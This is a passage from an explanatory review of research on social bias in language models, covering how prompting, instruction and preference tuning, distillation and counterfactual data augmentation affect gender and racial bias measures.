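The high correlations mean that each model leaned towards "he" or "she" for much the same occupations in both formats, although the size of the bias roughly halved in Llama 3 70B. For Llama 3 8B, almost all the improvement came from sentences where grammar determines the answer, on which the bias fell from 27.7 points to 5.6. On ambiguous sentences, the bias stayed at 46 points, although the model could have answered "Unknown".

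These correlations are much higher than the 0.43 that Steed and colleagues found for occupations in RoBERTa. Fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, but so may the way the correlations were measured. Steed and colleagues compared the results of two quite different tests, while the Apple researchers gave the same model the same sentences in two formats. Those results would be expected to agree closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what would happen on a different task, such as screening job applications.

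Asking for fairness had little effect. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama 3 8B had a bias of 27.8 points. This fell to 25.8 when the prompt asked for an answer that promotes gender equality, and rose to 32.8 when the prompt told the model to embrace misogyny. Across the four models, the correlation with the original biases stayed at or above 0.92.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same team, tested stronger ways to remove the bias. A prompt with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, weighted towards the most biased occupations, lowered Llama 3 8B's score to 15.1, but the correlation was still 0.91. Having the model explain or revise its answers made the bias slightly worse. A method that first poses the question with neutral placeholders, then restores the original words, cut the score to 5.7. In the other three models, however,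 the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above.

Prompts that opened with invented generalisations, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, reversed the pattern. The correlation for Llama 3 8B was −0.47, with a remaining bias of 9.3 points. So a prompt can override a stereotype, but these did so by supplying the opposite stereotype.

Fairness prompts can also overcorrect. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024) found that models already favoured people of low socioeconomic status, and that fairness prompts strengthened this preference. Newer models may follow such prompts better. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that fairness instructions worked significantly better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5.

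### What models state and what they associate

Instruction tuning changes the weights, but it reduced bias only modestly on the pronoun task. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two of their models before and after instruction tuning. Bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. The correlations were 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

Preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, targets offensive answers more directly. Several studies argue that it suppresses the prejudice a model states openly but leaves the underlying associations in place.

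Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested the claim without mentioning race. They took tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and paired them with versions in standard American English. The models then had to complete a sentence of the form "A person who says (tweet) tends to be (blank)". For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, the comparison amounts to

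$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in African American English})}{p(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}$$

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When it had only a speaker's use of African American English to go on, its five strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

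The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compares GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
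| Given only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between stated and unstated prejudice widened because the stated stereotypes improved, a change that is statistically significant. The change in dialect prejudice is not significant, so there is no clear evidence here that it got worse. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also separate releases, so human feedback may not be the only difference between them.

The prejudice affected hypothetical verdicts too. Overall, the models tested convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for the first group and 22.8% for the second. But the defendant's text was the only evidence the models had in these trials.

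Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people link groups with attributes. Their version gives a chatbot a shuffled list of words and has it write one of two group words, such as "Julia" or "Ben", next to each. If $a$ is the share of wedding-related words that go to Julia and $b$ is the share of office-related words that go to Ben, the score is

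$$\text{bias} = a + b - 1$$

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In one run on race, GPT-4 gave all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive ones to "white". Across eight chat models from 2023 and 2024, Bai and colleagues found significant biases on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They tested only finished models, so their results do not show whether preference training reduced these associations, strengthened them or left them unchanged.

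### Race or colour?

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3 70B using 9,232 prompts on race. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with a statement linking "black" to, for example, guilt or weapons. The implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself, so an unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

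| | Pretrained model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: gives the negative word to "black" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

On this test, the later training strengthened the association. Sun and colleagues looked for the reason inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied its internal state at the words "black" and "white" into a second prompt, which asked whether an unspecified word referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour when the states came from the chat model, but leaned slightly towards race when they came from the pretrained model. They suggest that the later training tied the model's safeguards to the concept of race, so that they do not activate when the model represents "black" as a colour.

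If that is right, the result is weaker evidence of hidden racism than it first appears. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which make race clearer, the chat model's implicit bias was 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. English also uses "black" for bad things in phrases that have nothing to do with people, such as "a black mood". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. This is a reasonable standard for judging what a chatbot writes, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would treat a Black person. The dialect results are harder to explain this way, because those prompts ask about a person.

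### Evidence that the biases have fallen

The main evidence on the other side comes from tests such as the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Its ambiguous questions describe people from different groups but leave out the information needed to answer. One describes two unemployed people, one Black and one White, and asks who didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose this answer on 98% of such questions, even though it showed strong associations on their own test.

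Developers report bias tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic includes BBQ in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026). In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the same month, Anthropic says these models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) instead includes a test of "first-person fairness", which is whether a chatbot treats its own users differently, for example because of their names. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes an earlier study of this kind, covering 66 tasks, and notes that it dealt mainly with English conversations and common American names.

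A model could score well on BBQ only because it has learned to answer carefully when a question names a group. Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, rewrote the questions so that names, cultural cues or traits implied the group instead. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 7%, with the largest fall for sexual orientation. This suggests that BBQ misses some bias, but that most of GPT-4o's good performance did not depend on explicit labels.

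The improvement also appears outside question answering. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences that began with words such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with instruction or preference training did.

Even word associations can weaken when a model reasons before it answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word test on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but these are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The scores of Gemini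 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near good and bad things respectively. Reasoning did not significantly reduce these associations in any of the models. One possible explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply what it learned about stereotypes in later training. Claude's weights were the same with and without reasoning, so the associations were still there, but the model relied on them less.

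### Do associations predict decisions?

Indirect tests matter most if they predict how a model will treat people. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent profiles of two people and divide two tasks between them, such as leading workshops on weddings and on management. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by about 2.7 ($e^{0.986}$).

That estimate has a weakness. To match each association score with a decision, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, so the word pairs it had just listed could have influenced its decision. They also designed the decisions to mirror the word test. The bias was smaller when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for women studying the humanities.

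In other experiments, the decisions did not follow the stereotypes. *Discrimination by LLMs* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o disadvantaged traditionally privileged groups when forced to choose, and that their summaries were relatively unbiased. In Abdullah X's tests of 2026 models, strong associations between surnames and status had little effect on how the models scored applicants. Predictions from association tests can apparently be wrong even about which group a decision will favour.

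These results are less contradictory if preference training mainly teaches a model to be careful when it recognises that a question is about a social group. It may then treat the groups equally or even overcorrect. The older associations have more influence when the cue is a dialect or an ambiguous word, especially if the prompt contains little other evidence. This would explain why a model can do well on BBQ and badly on the dialect test without either result being a mistake.

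### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing a model before and after training shows what changed, but not whether the finished model's biases came from pretraining or from the instruction data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the two by swapping instruction datasets between models. It measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Only one of the 32 was stereotyping, so the results apply to social biases mainly by analogy.

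Researchers fine-tuned two open models, OLMo and T5, which had shown different biases after instruction tuning. They trained each model on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then gave each resulting model 32 bias scores and used the distance between two models' scores to measure how much their biases differed.

| How the models are grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
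|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction dataset | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The separation was statistically significant but not large. Grouping models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.10, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.03. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct.

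Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, the belief-bias score was close to zero in pretrained T5 and OLMo. After their original instruction tuning, it was 0.50 in T5 and −0.32 in OLMo. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, the score stayed positive in most T5 versions and negative in most OLMo versions. This suggests that instruction tuning made the bias appear, but that its direction depended mostly on the pretrained model.

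The researchers trained only small added modules and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have led them to underestimate the influence of the instruction data. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. A more basic limitation is that OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't show that pretraining text alone caused the difference. The researchers also didn't test preference training, which targets social prejudice much more directly than these instruction datasets do.

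### Can further fine-tuning bring a suppressed bias back?

If later training only suppresses a bias, further fine-tuning might restore it, perhaps even when the new data have nothing to do with social groups. A direct test would measure the same bias in a pretrained model, in its preference-trained version, and in that version after more fine-tuning. The bias has returned if the extra fine-tuning moves it back towards its level in the pretrained model. A general loss of accuracy would not show that the bias has returned, because a model can make more mistakes without making them unevenly across groups.

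Sun and colleagues further fine-tuned a finished chat model, Llama 3 8B, to reduce its bias. They trained it on 431 examples in which a question used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answer treated the words as referring to race. The share of negative words that the model assigned to "black" fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Its agreement with openly prejudiced statements fell from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers they trained.

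A few hundred examples were therefore enough to change a bias that had remained after the developer's own training. In principle, a small dataset could also shift the bias in the other direction. But these examples were about race, so they are not evidence of what harmless data on another subject would do. The effect may also depend on the model. Before this fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter chat model agreed with prejudiced statements far more often than the 70-billion-parameter one (61.1% against 8.1%), so there was much less suppression for fine-tuning to undo in the smaller model.

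Further fine-tuning can also make a bias score misleading. When Sun and colleagues trained all of the layers, the share of responses with no clear answer rose from 0.7% to 16.8%, and the model sometimes failed to answer even when the prompt contained the information it needed. Some of the apparent fall in bias may therefore have come from the model not answering. Training only the earlier layers kept such responses to 3.7% and still reduced the share of biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%.

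## Is a distilled model more or less biased than its teacher?

Fine-tuning changes a model that already has its associations, whereas distillation usually trains a smaller model that has to relearn many of them from its teacher, so they can change more. Studies from 2021 to 2023 disagree about whether distillation increases or reduces bias, sometimes for the same student. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, trained their own version of DistilBERT, which averaged 0.992 on six SEAT tests for gender. Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, obtained 0.138 for DistilBERT and 0.620 for BERT. Relative to that BERT score, DistilBERT would be 1.6 times as biased as its teacher by the first figure and less than a quarter as biased by the second.

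### What exact imitation would do

Suppose a teacher gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30% in "(blank) is a doctor". The distillation loss is zero only when the student gives the same probabilities, so a student that imitates the teacher perfectly has the same skew. Raising the distillation temperature does not change this. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities flatten to about 60:40, but training flattens the student's in the same way, so a student that matches the teacher at T = 2 returns to 70:30 at T = 1.

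The other part of the loss, which trains the student to predict the actual text, usually has too little weight to shift the balance much. A larger change happens only if the student fails to match its teacher or the training data misrepresent the teacher's probabilities.

### Students that came out more biased

Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases in Pre-Trained Transformers*, measured gender and racial bias in several published models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DistilBERT. Ahn and colleagues and Hessenthaler and colleagues both cite the paper as finding that distilled models are more biased. Silva and colleagues also warn that WEAT, the word-level relative of SEAT, is ineffective for models of this kind.

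DistilBERT differs from BERT in both size and training loss, so a difference in bias between the two published models could come from either. Ahn and colleagues therefore trained their own students on 30% of DistilBERT's training text. When they varied the number of layers, students with fewer layers had higher SEAT scores (r = −0.82). They then kept the size fixed and removed parts of the loss. The last column of the table gives the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks.

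| Training loss | Average SEAT score | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.992 | 76.7 |
| Without aligning internal representations | 0.960 | 76.3 |
| Without matching the teacher's probabilities | 0.670 | 75.2 |

Matching the teacher's probabilities therefore made the student both more capable and more biased on this measure. The average conceals an uneven result, though. A single test, which links men's and women's names with mathematics and art, fell from 1.428 to 0.139, and this accounts for almost three-quarters of the total reduction. Two of the tests that use pronouns went up. (The six scores for the last version actually average 0.697, slightly more than the published 0.670.)

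Ahn and colleagues give no SEAT score for BERT, the teacher, so their experiments show what makes one student more biased than another but not that any student was more biased than BERT.

SEAT results are also difficult to compare between models of different sizes. Because the effect size is relative to the spread of the association scores, it would stay the same if every association in a student were a tenth as strong as in its teacher. A large effect size means the association is consistent across sentences, but it may still be weak.

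Hessenthaler and colleagues compared students with their own teachers. They fine-tuned three BERT teachers for each of two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and rating how similar two sentences are. They then distilled these teachers into students with 1 to 12 layers for the first task and 1 to 10 for the second. They measured biases about gender, race, age and illness with WEAT and SEAT, and tested gender bias on the tasks themselves. One test has nearly two million sentence pairs, such as "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". In every pair, the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second, so the right answer is "neutral".

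The students' biases were mostly in the same range as their teachers', so distillation mainly transferred bias. Within that range, students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. On most tests, but not the one for illness, bias peaked in students with four layers and declined in smaller ones, whose accuracy was dropping quickly. Narrowing the layers had effects similar to removing them.

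These results are noisy. Bias scores varied widely, even among teachers that differed only in their random initialization. The choice of which teacher layers to copy into a four-layer student also had a large effect on its accuracy and bias. A published student such as DistilBERT is one outcome of such choices, and another student of the same size might have been more or less biased.

Another weakness of the sentence-pair test is that it counts every answer other than "neutral" as biased. A student that wrongly answers "yes" equally often for "the man" and "the woman" gets a bad score even though it treats them the same. Some of the apparent bias in the smaller students may be poor performance on the task.

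### Students that came out less biased

Delobelle and Berendt used ordinary distilled models as baselines for a method of correcting the teacher's outputs. On job titles from Kurita and colleagues' list, BERT's log-probability bias score was 1.16 and DistilBERT's was −0.27. This means that a job title multiplied the odds of "he" against "she" by about 3.2 in BERT and by about 0.76 in DistilBERT. The student had lost the teacher's association of job titles with "he" and weakly associated them with "she" instead.

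The same happened in Dutch, where the score fell from 1.13 in a model called RobBERT to −0.45 in its distilled version, RobBERTje. But Delobelle and Berendt also compared how each model ranked the two pronouns among possible words for the blank. RobBERT ranked "he" an average of 7.47 places ahead of "she", and RobBERTje still ranked it 6.66 places ahead.

Both results can be right, because the log-probability score removes the model's general preference for "he". To take invented numbers, suppose a student gives "he" 80% and "she" 10% in "(blank) is a (blank)", and 78% and 12% in "(blank) is a doctor". The score is

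$$\log\frac{0.78}{0.80} - \log\frac{0.12}{0.10} \approx -0.21$$

so the word "doctor" favours "she" slightly. The student would still write "he" six and a half times as often. Anyone who reads its sentences sees the pronouns and not the corrected score, and for that reader distillation would have changed little.

Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained six students with between 4 and 10 of its 12 blocks of layers. To test for gender bias, they used pairs of sentences from WinoBias that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The farmer asked the designer what she could do to help" and its "he" version. Smaller students more often preferred the version that went against the stereotype. On StereoSet, which also covers race, nationality and professions, results varied little with student size.

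The students were also worse at predicting text. Xu and Hu had trained them on about a hundredth of GPT-2's training data, and the students that predicted worst had the least bias. Xu and Hu acknowledge this as a weakness and call the evidence on bias inconclusive. A model that has learned too little can look unbiased on this test by choosing each version about half the time. The log-probability score can also make such a model look unbiased.

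The same paper reports that students generated less toxic text than GPT-2, including for prompts from a source that GPT-2 had never trained on. But the students' continuations were only about half as long, which left less room for offensive text.

Gonçalves and Strubell checked for this problem with StereoSet's language score. StereoSet offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated candidate for each sentence, and the language score measures how often a model prefers a meaningful candidate to the unrelated one. Random guessing would give a language score of about 50. CrowS-Pairs, another test, offers two nearly identical sentences, one of them more stereotyped. For both tests, the bias score is the percentage of stereotyped choices, so 50 is ideal.

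| | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 57.25 | 51.15 | 60.15 | 52.87 |
| StereoSet, gender | 60.28 | 51.55 | 66.32 | 64.28 |
| StereoSet, race | 57.03 | 50.63 | 61.67 | 61.31 |
| SEAT, gender | 0.620 | 0.138 | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| StereoSet, language score | 84.17 | 53.87 | 88.95 | 89.19 |

On StereoSet, DistilBERT looks almost free of bias, but its language score is close to guessing. Sanh and colleagues reported that it retains 97% of BERT's performance, which is hard to reconcile with such a low score, so the test may have mishandled this model. Either way, these results are weak evidence about its bias.

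DistilRoBERTa is the better comparison because it kept the language score of RoBERTa, the model it was distilled from. Its biases on StereoSet and SEAT were close to RoBERTa's, though slightly higher on SEAT. On CrowS-Pairs, its gender bias was more than seven points lower than RoBERTa's, but its religious bias was higher, at 63.81 compared with 60.95. A researcher who used only one of these tests could have reported transfer, suppression or amplification, depending on the test and the type of bias.

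The sevenfold gap between the two SEAT scores for DistilBERT remains hard to explain. Ahn and colleagues trained their student on less text, and the two teams may also have extracted the sentence vectors differently, but neither difference is an obvious reason for such a large gap.

### How much does size explain?

Ahn et al. and Hessenthaler et al. both suggest that distillation amplifies bias because the student model has limited capacity. They cite earlier evidence that weak models rely more on biases in their training data. A small model may learn that "doctor" goes with "he" but lack the capacity to learn the subtler cues that should override this association.

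The best evidence against smaller size as a complete explanation comes from Hessenthaler and colleagues' own experiments. Their 12-layer students were as large as the teachers and about as accurate on the task, yet they were often more biased. The teachers had gone through BERT's pretraining, while the students started with random weights and learned by distillation on the task. Without that pretraining, students of any size may have relied on cruder patterns.

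Other evidence suggests that a smaller model should be less biased. Gonçalves and Strubell examined Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data without distillation. For the best checkpoint at each size, StereoSet's gender score rose from 59.8 at 70 million parameters to 69.0 at 6.9 billion. Bias also tended to increase with the language score, since on a test of this kind, learning more about how people write includes learning more of their stereotypes.

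Xu and Hu tried to separate the effects of distillation and size using DialoGPT, a chatbot whose three sizes were each trained without a teacher. They found no steady decline in bias or toxicity from the large version to the small one, and concluded that distillation itself must have caused the decline in GPT-2's distilled students. But they compared different models with different training data, and did not match the students' prediction quality to GPT-2's, so the students' weaker language skills could still explain the decline.

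Delobelle and Berendt suggest that distillation acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout, another form of regularisation, switches off random parts of the network during training. If regularisation reduces bias in general, extra dropout should reduce it in BERT. Gonçalves and Strubell's results for a version of BERT with extra dropout offer a partial test. Its gender score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 57.25 to 55.34, but its StereoSet score rose slightly and its SEAT score rose from 0.620 to 0.765. Whether regularisation appears to reduce bias therefore also depends on the measure.

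### How one student can look both fairer and less fair

A made-up case shows how limited capacity could produce opposite results on different tests. Suppose a teacher fills in pronouns in many sentences. In four-fifths of them, nothing indicates the person's gender, and the teacher gives "he" a probability of 70%. The other fifth clearly concern a woman, for example because an earlier sentence calls her someone's mother, and the teacher gives "he" only 5% in those.

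Now suppose the student is too small to use such clues and must give "he" the same probability $s$ everywhere. If $w_k$ is the share of sentences of each kind and $t_k$ is the teacher's probability of "he" in them, the student minimises

$$-\sum_k w_k\big[t_k \log s + (1-t_k)\log(1-s)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average of the teacher's probabilities:

$$s = \sum_k w_k t_k = 0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.57$$

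| Probability of "he" | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| No clue to gender | 70% | 57% |
| Clearly about a woman | 5% | 57% |
| All sentences together | 57% | 57% |

Distillation would appear to suppress bias in a test with neutral templates, because the student is closer to 50:50 than its teacher. It would appear to increase bias in a test with sentences about identifiable women, because the student gets their gender wrong 57% of the time and the teacher only 5%. Counting pronouns over all the sentences would show no difference between the two models. The student would do better on the neutral templates even though it is a worse model of English and has learned nothing about fairness.

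This may partly explain why DistilBERT does well on tests with short templates, but it cannot explain every result. In the example, bias on neutral sentences can only fall, whereas Hessenthaler and colleagues found higher bias on intrinsic measures too. They also found higher bias in students large enough to learn the clues.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, makes a related argument about how developers evaluate students today. If $m$ is the main test score, $T$ the teacher and $S$ the student, developers tend to treat $m(S) \approx m(T)$ as evidence that the student has kept the teacher's other abilities $c_i$ as well:

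$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c_i(S) \approx c_i(T)$$

A distilled model can match its teacher's overall score and still differ from it in bias, because training and testing constrain only the behaviour they measure. Wang lists behaviour towards subgroups among the things that can change unnoticed, and proposes that developers publish a statement of what each student model has lost. Some losses are acceptable, since not all of a teacher's behaviour is worth preserving. For social bias, a useful statement would give both models' error rates by group alongside the overall score.

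### Does a higher distillation temperature make students fairer?

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained BERT to separate toxic posts from harmless ones in HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. They then distilled this model into students with DistilBERT's architecture, varying the distillation temperature, and trained other students of the same design without a teacher. Each result is an average over five runs.

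One of their measures, the equalized odds difference, extends the true-positive-rate gap to false alarms:

$$\mathrm{EOD} = \max\big(|\Delta \mathrm{TPR}|,\ |\Delta \mathrm{FPR}|\big)$$

Here $\Delta \mathrm{TPR}$ is the difference between two groups of posts in how often the classifier recognises toxic ones, and $\Delta \mathrm{FPR}$ is the difference in how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. The table gives the measure in percentage points, and lower values are fairer.

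| Model | Accuracy | Difference by gender | Difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.8% | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Student without a teacher | 73.3% | 4.79 | 6.41 |
| Distilled at T = 1 | 73.6% | 4.35 | 6.18 |
| Distilled at T = 5 | 74.1% | 2.97 | 3.78 |
| Distilled at T = 9 | 73.7% | 1.28 | 2.99 |

Students became fairer as the distillation temperature rose, while their accuracy barely changed. At T = 9, the difference by gender was smaller than the teacher's, but the difference by race was still more than twice the teacher's. A second measure, the difference in how often the classifier labels each group's posts toxic, fell below the teacher's for both attributes (0.76 against the teacher's 1.10 for gender, and 1.16 against 1.64 for race).

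The comparison groups are broad. For race, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared posts about any racial group with posts that did not concern race. A classifier could score well while treating posts about Black people much more harshly than posts about white people.

Their image experiments suggest why temperature helps. They counted how many of 1,000 image categories showed a significant difference in relative accuracy between the distilled student and its teacher. In one pair of models, the number fell from 314 at T = 2 to 86 at T = 10, while the number that differed from a student trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 408. Higher temperatures therefore brought the student's pattern of accuracy across categories closer to the teacher's. In the table above, the teacher was much fairer than the student trained alone, so resembling it made the distilled student fairer, though a biased teacher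 might have had the opposite effect.

That explanation does not cover the cases where the student overtook its teacher. Raising the temperature also helps only up to a point. In the image tests, at temperatures of 20 to 40, the teacher's probabilities became almost uniform and the students lost both accuracy and fairness. A moderately high temperature is not enough by itself. Hessenthaler and colleagues chose between temperatures of 4 and 8, well inside the range that worked here, and still found that students were often more biased than their teachers.

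A student can be less fair than its teacher and still be fairer than a model of the same size trained without a teacher, as the HateXplain students were at T = 5. The literature often conflates these two comparisons, but the second may matter more to someone who needs a small model. In Ahn and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, removing the teacher's probabilities lowered the average SEAT score, although that student still learned to align its internal representations with the teacher's. The results may differ because Ahn and colleagues' teacher provided general associations between words, while the HateXplain teacher had learned a particular judgement and made it fairly evenly across groups.

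### Students that learn from a teacher's text

The students so far learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Many current students learn only from text that the teacher has written, and this introduces a second kind of temperature, which the developer sets when sampling the text. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes a probability $p$ for "he" into

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

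if "he" and "she" are the only options. At T = 1, a 70:30 preference stays at 70:30. At T = 0.5, it becomes $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 84:16. A low sampling temperature makes text more predictable, and developers may choose it for that reason. A student that imitates this text perfectly will then have a stronger bias than the teacher's underlying probabilities, even if the student is just as large.

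Distillation temperature and sampling temperature use the same formula but affect the student differently. Distillation temperature applies to both the teacher and the student during training, so its effect cancels out when the student matches the teacher. Sampling temperature applies only to the teacher's text, and nothing in the student's training reverses its effect. Sharpening therefore cannot explain the amplification that Hessenthaler and colleagues found, because their students learned directly from the teacher's outputs rather than from sampled text. It could matter for students that learn from text, especially if they then teach other students.

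The best-known students of this kind are several smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these students with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes on BBQ, the test whose ambiguous questions have "not enough information" as the correct answer.

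Wu and colleagues report how often each model answered ambiguous questions correctly. When a model named a person or group instead, they calculated how often its choice went against the stereotype. Multiplying the error rate by the share of choices that followed the stereotype gives a rough estimate of the share of all ambiguous questions that received a stereotyped answer.

| Model | Correct | Errors that go against the stereotype | Stereotyped answers, of all questions |
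|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 82% | 56% | 7.9% |
| Llama 8B, student of R1 | 90% | 51% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned | 93% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 32B, student of R1 | 95% | 51% | 2.5% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the students became more accurate without becoming less biased. This reasonably describes Llama's errors, about half of which still followed the stereotype. But both students made fewer errors, and on this estimate both gave fewer stereotyped answers overall. For questions about nationality, however, the same calculation shows stereotyped answers rising from 14.6% to 16.2% for Llama and from 6.3% to 8.6% for Qwen.

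Wu and colleagues' examples show how written reasoning can lead a student to a biased answer. One question describes a Muslim and a Mormon who both fled a crime scene before a bomb exploded, and asks who probably planted it. The smaller student first wrote that the text did not give enough information, then mentioned associations between Muslims and terrorism, and finally chose the Muslim. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the bias in each step of the students' reasoning on questions about age. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning with more biased steps. This correlation doesn't show that the biased steps caused the wrong answers, since a student already heading for a stereotyped answer may write biased steps to justify it.

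None of these figures compares a student with R1 itself. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) also tests two of R1's students and several models without reasoning training, but not R1. Such comparisons can show whether learning from R1 is better or worse for a small model than ordinary instruction tuning, but not how much of R1's own bias the student has inherited.

Part of what a student learns from a reasoning model may be a procedure for avoiding biased answers. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 on the BBQ bias benchmark, with and without its reasoning. With reasoning, the student answered 84.3% of the ambiguous questions correctly and had a bias score of 6.6, where lower is better. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to 26.1%, worse than guessing among the three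 options, and its bias score roughly doubled to 13.1. The student had apparently learned to reason its way to "not enough information" but still had a strong tendency to name someone when it had to answer at once. A developer who turns off reasoning to save time or money could therefore make the system much more biased without changing its weights.

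## Can counterfactual training data reduce a bias?

If a model expects doctors to be men because most sentences about doctors in its training text contain "he", one remedy is to change the text. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, did this with a method they called counterfactual data augmentation. First, list pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". Next, copy each training example and replace every listed word in the copy with its partner. Then train the model on the originals and the copies together. If an example $x$ has a label $y$, such as an occupation, the copy keeps that label. The dataset $D$ becomes

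$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x),\, y) : (x,y) \in D\}$$

where $c(x)$ is the swapped version of $x$. Because both versions have the same label, gender no longer helps the model to predict it.

*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) proposed counterfactual data substitution, which swaps gendered words in the original text instead of adding a swapped copy. Each document has a 50% chance of having its gendered words swapped. The method was meant to avoid the unnatural statistics of duplicated text, in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times.

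Suppose a collection has 700 sentences about doctors with "he" and 300 with "she".

| Training text | "he" | "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Augmentation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Substitution at one half | about 500 | about 500 | 1,000 |
| Swapped copies only | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

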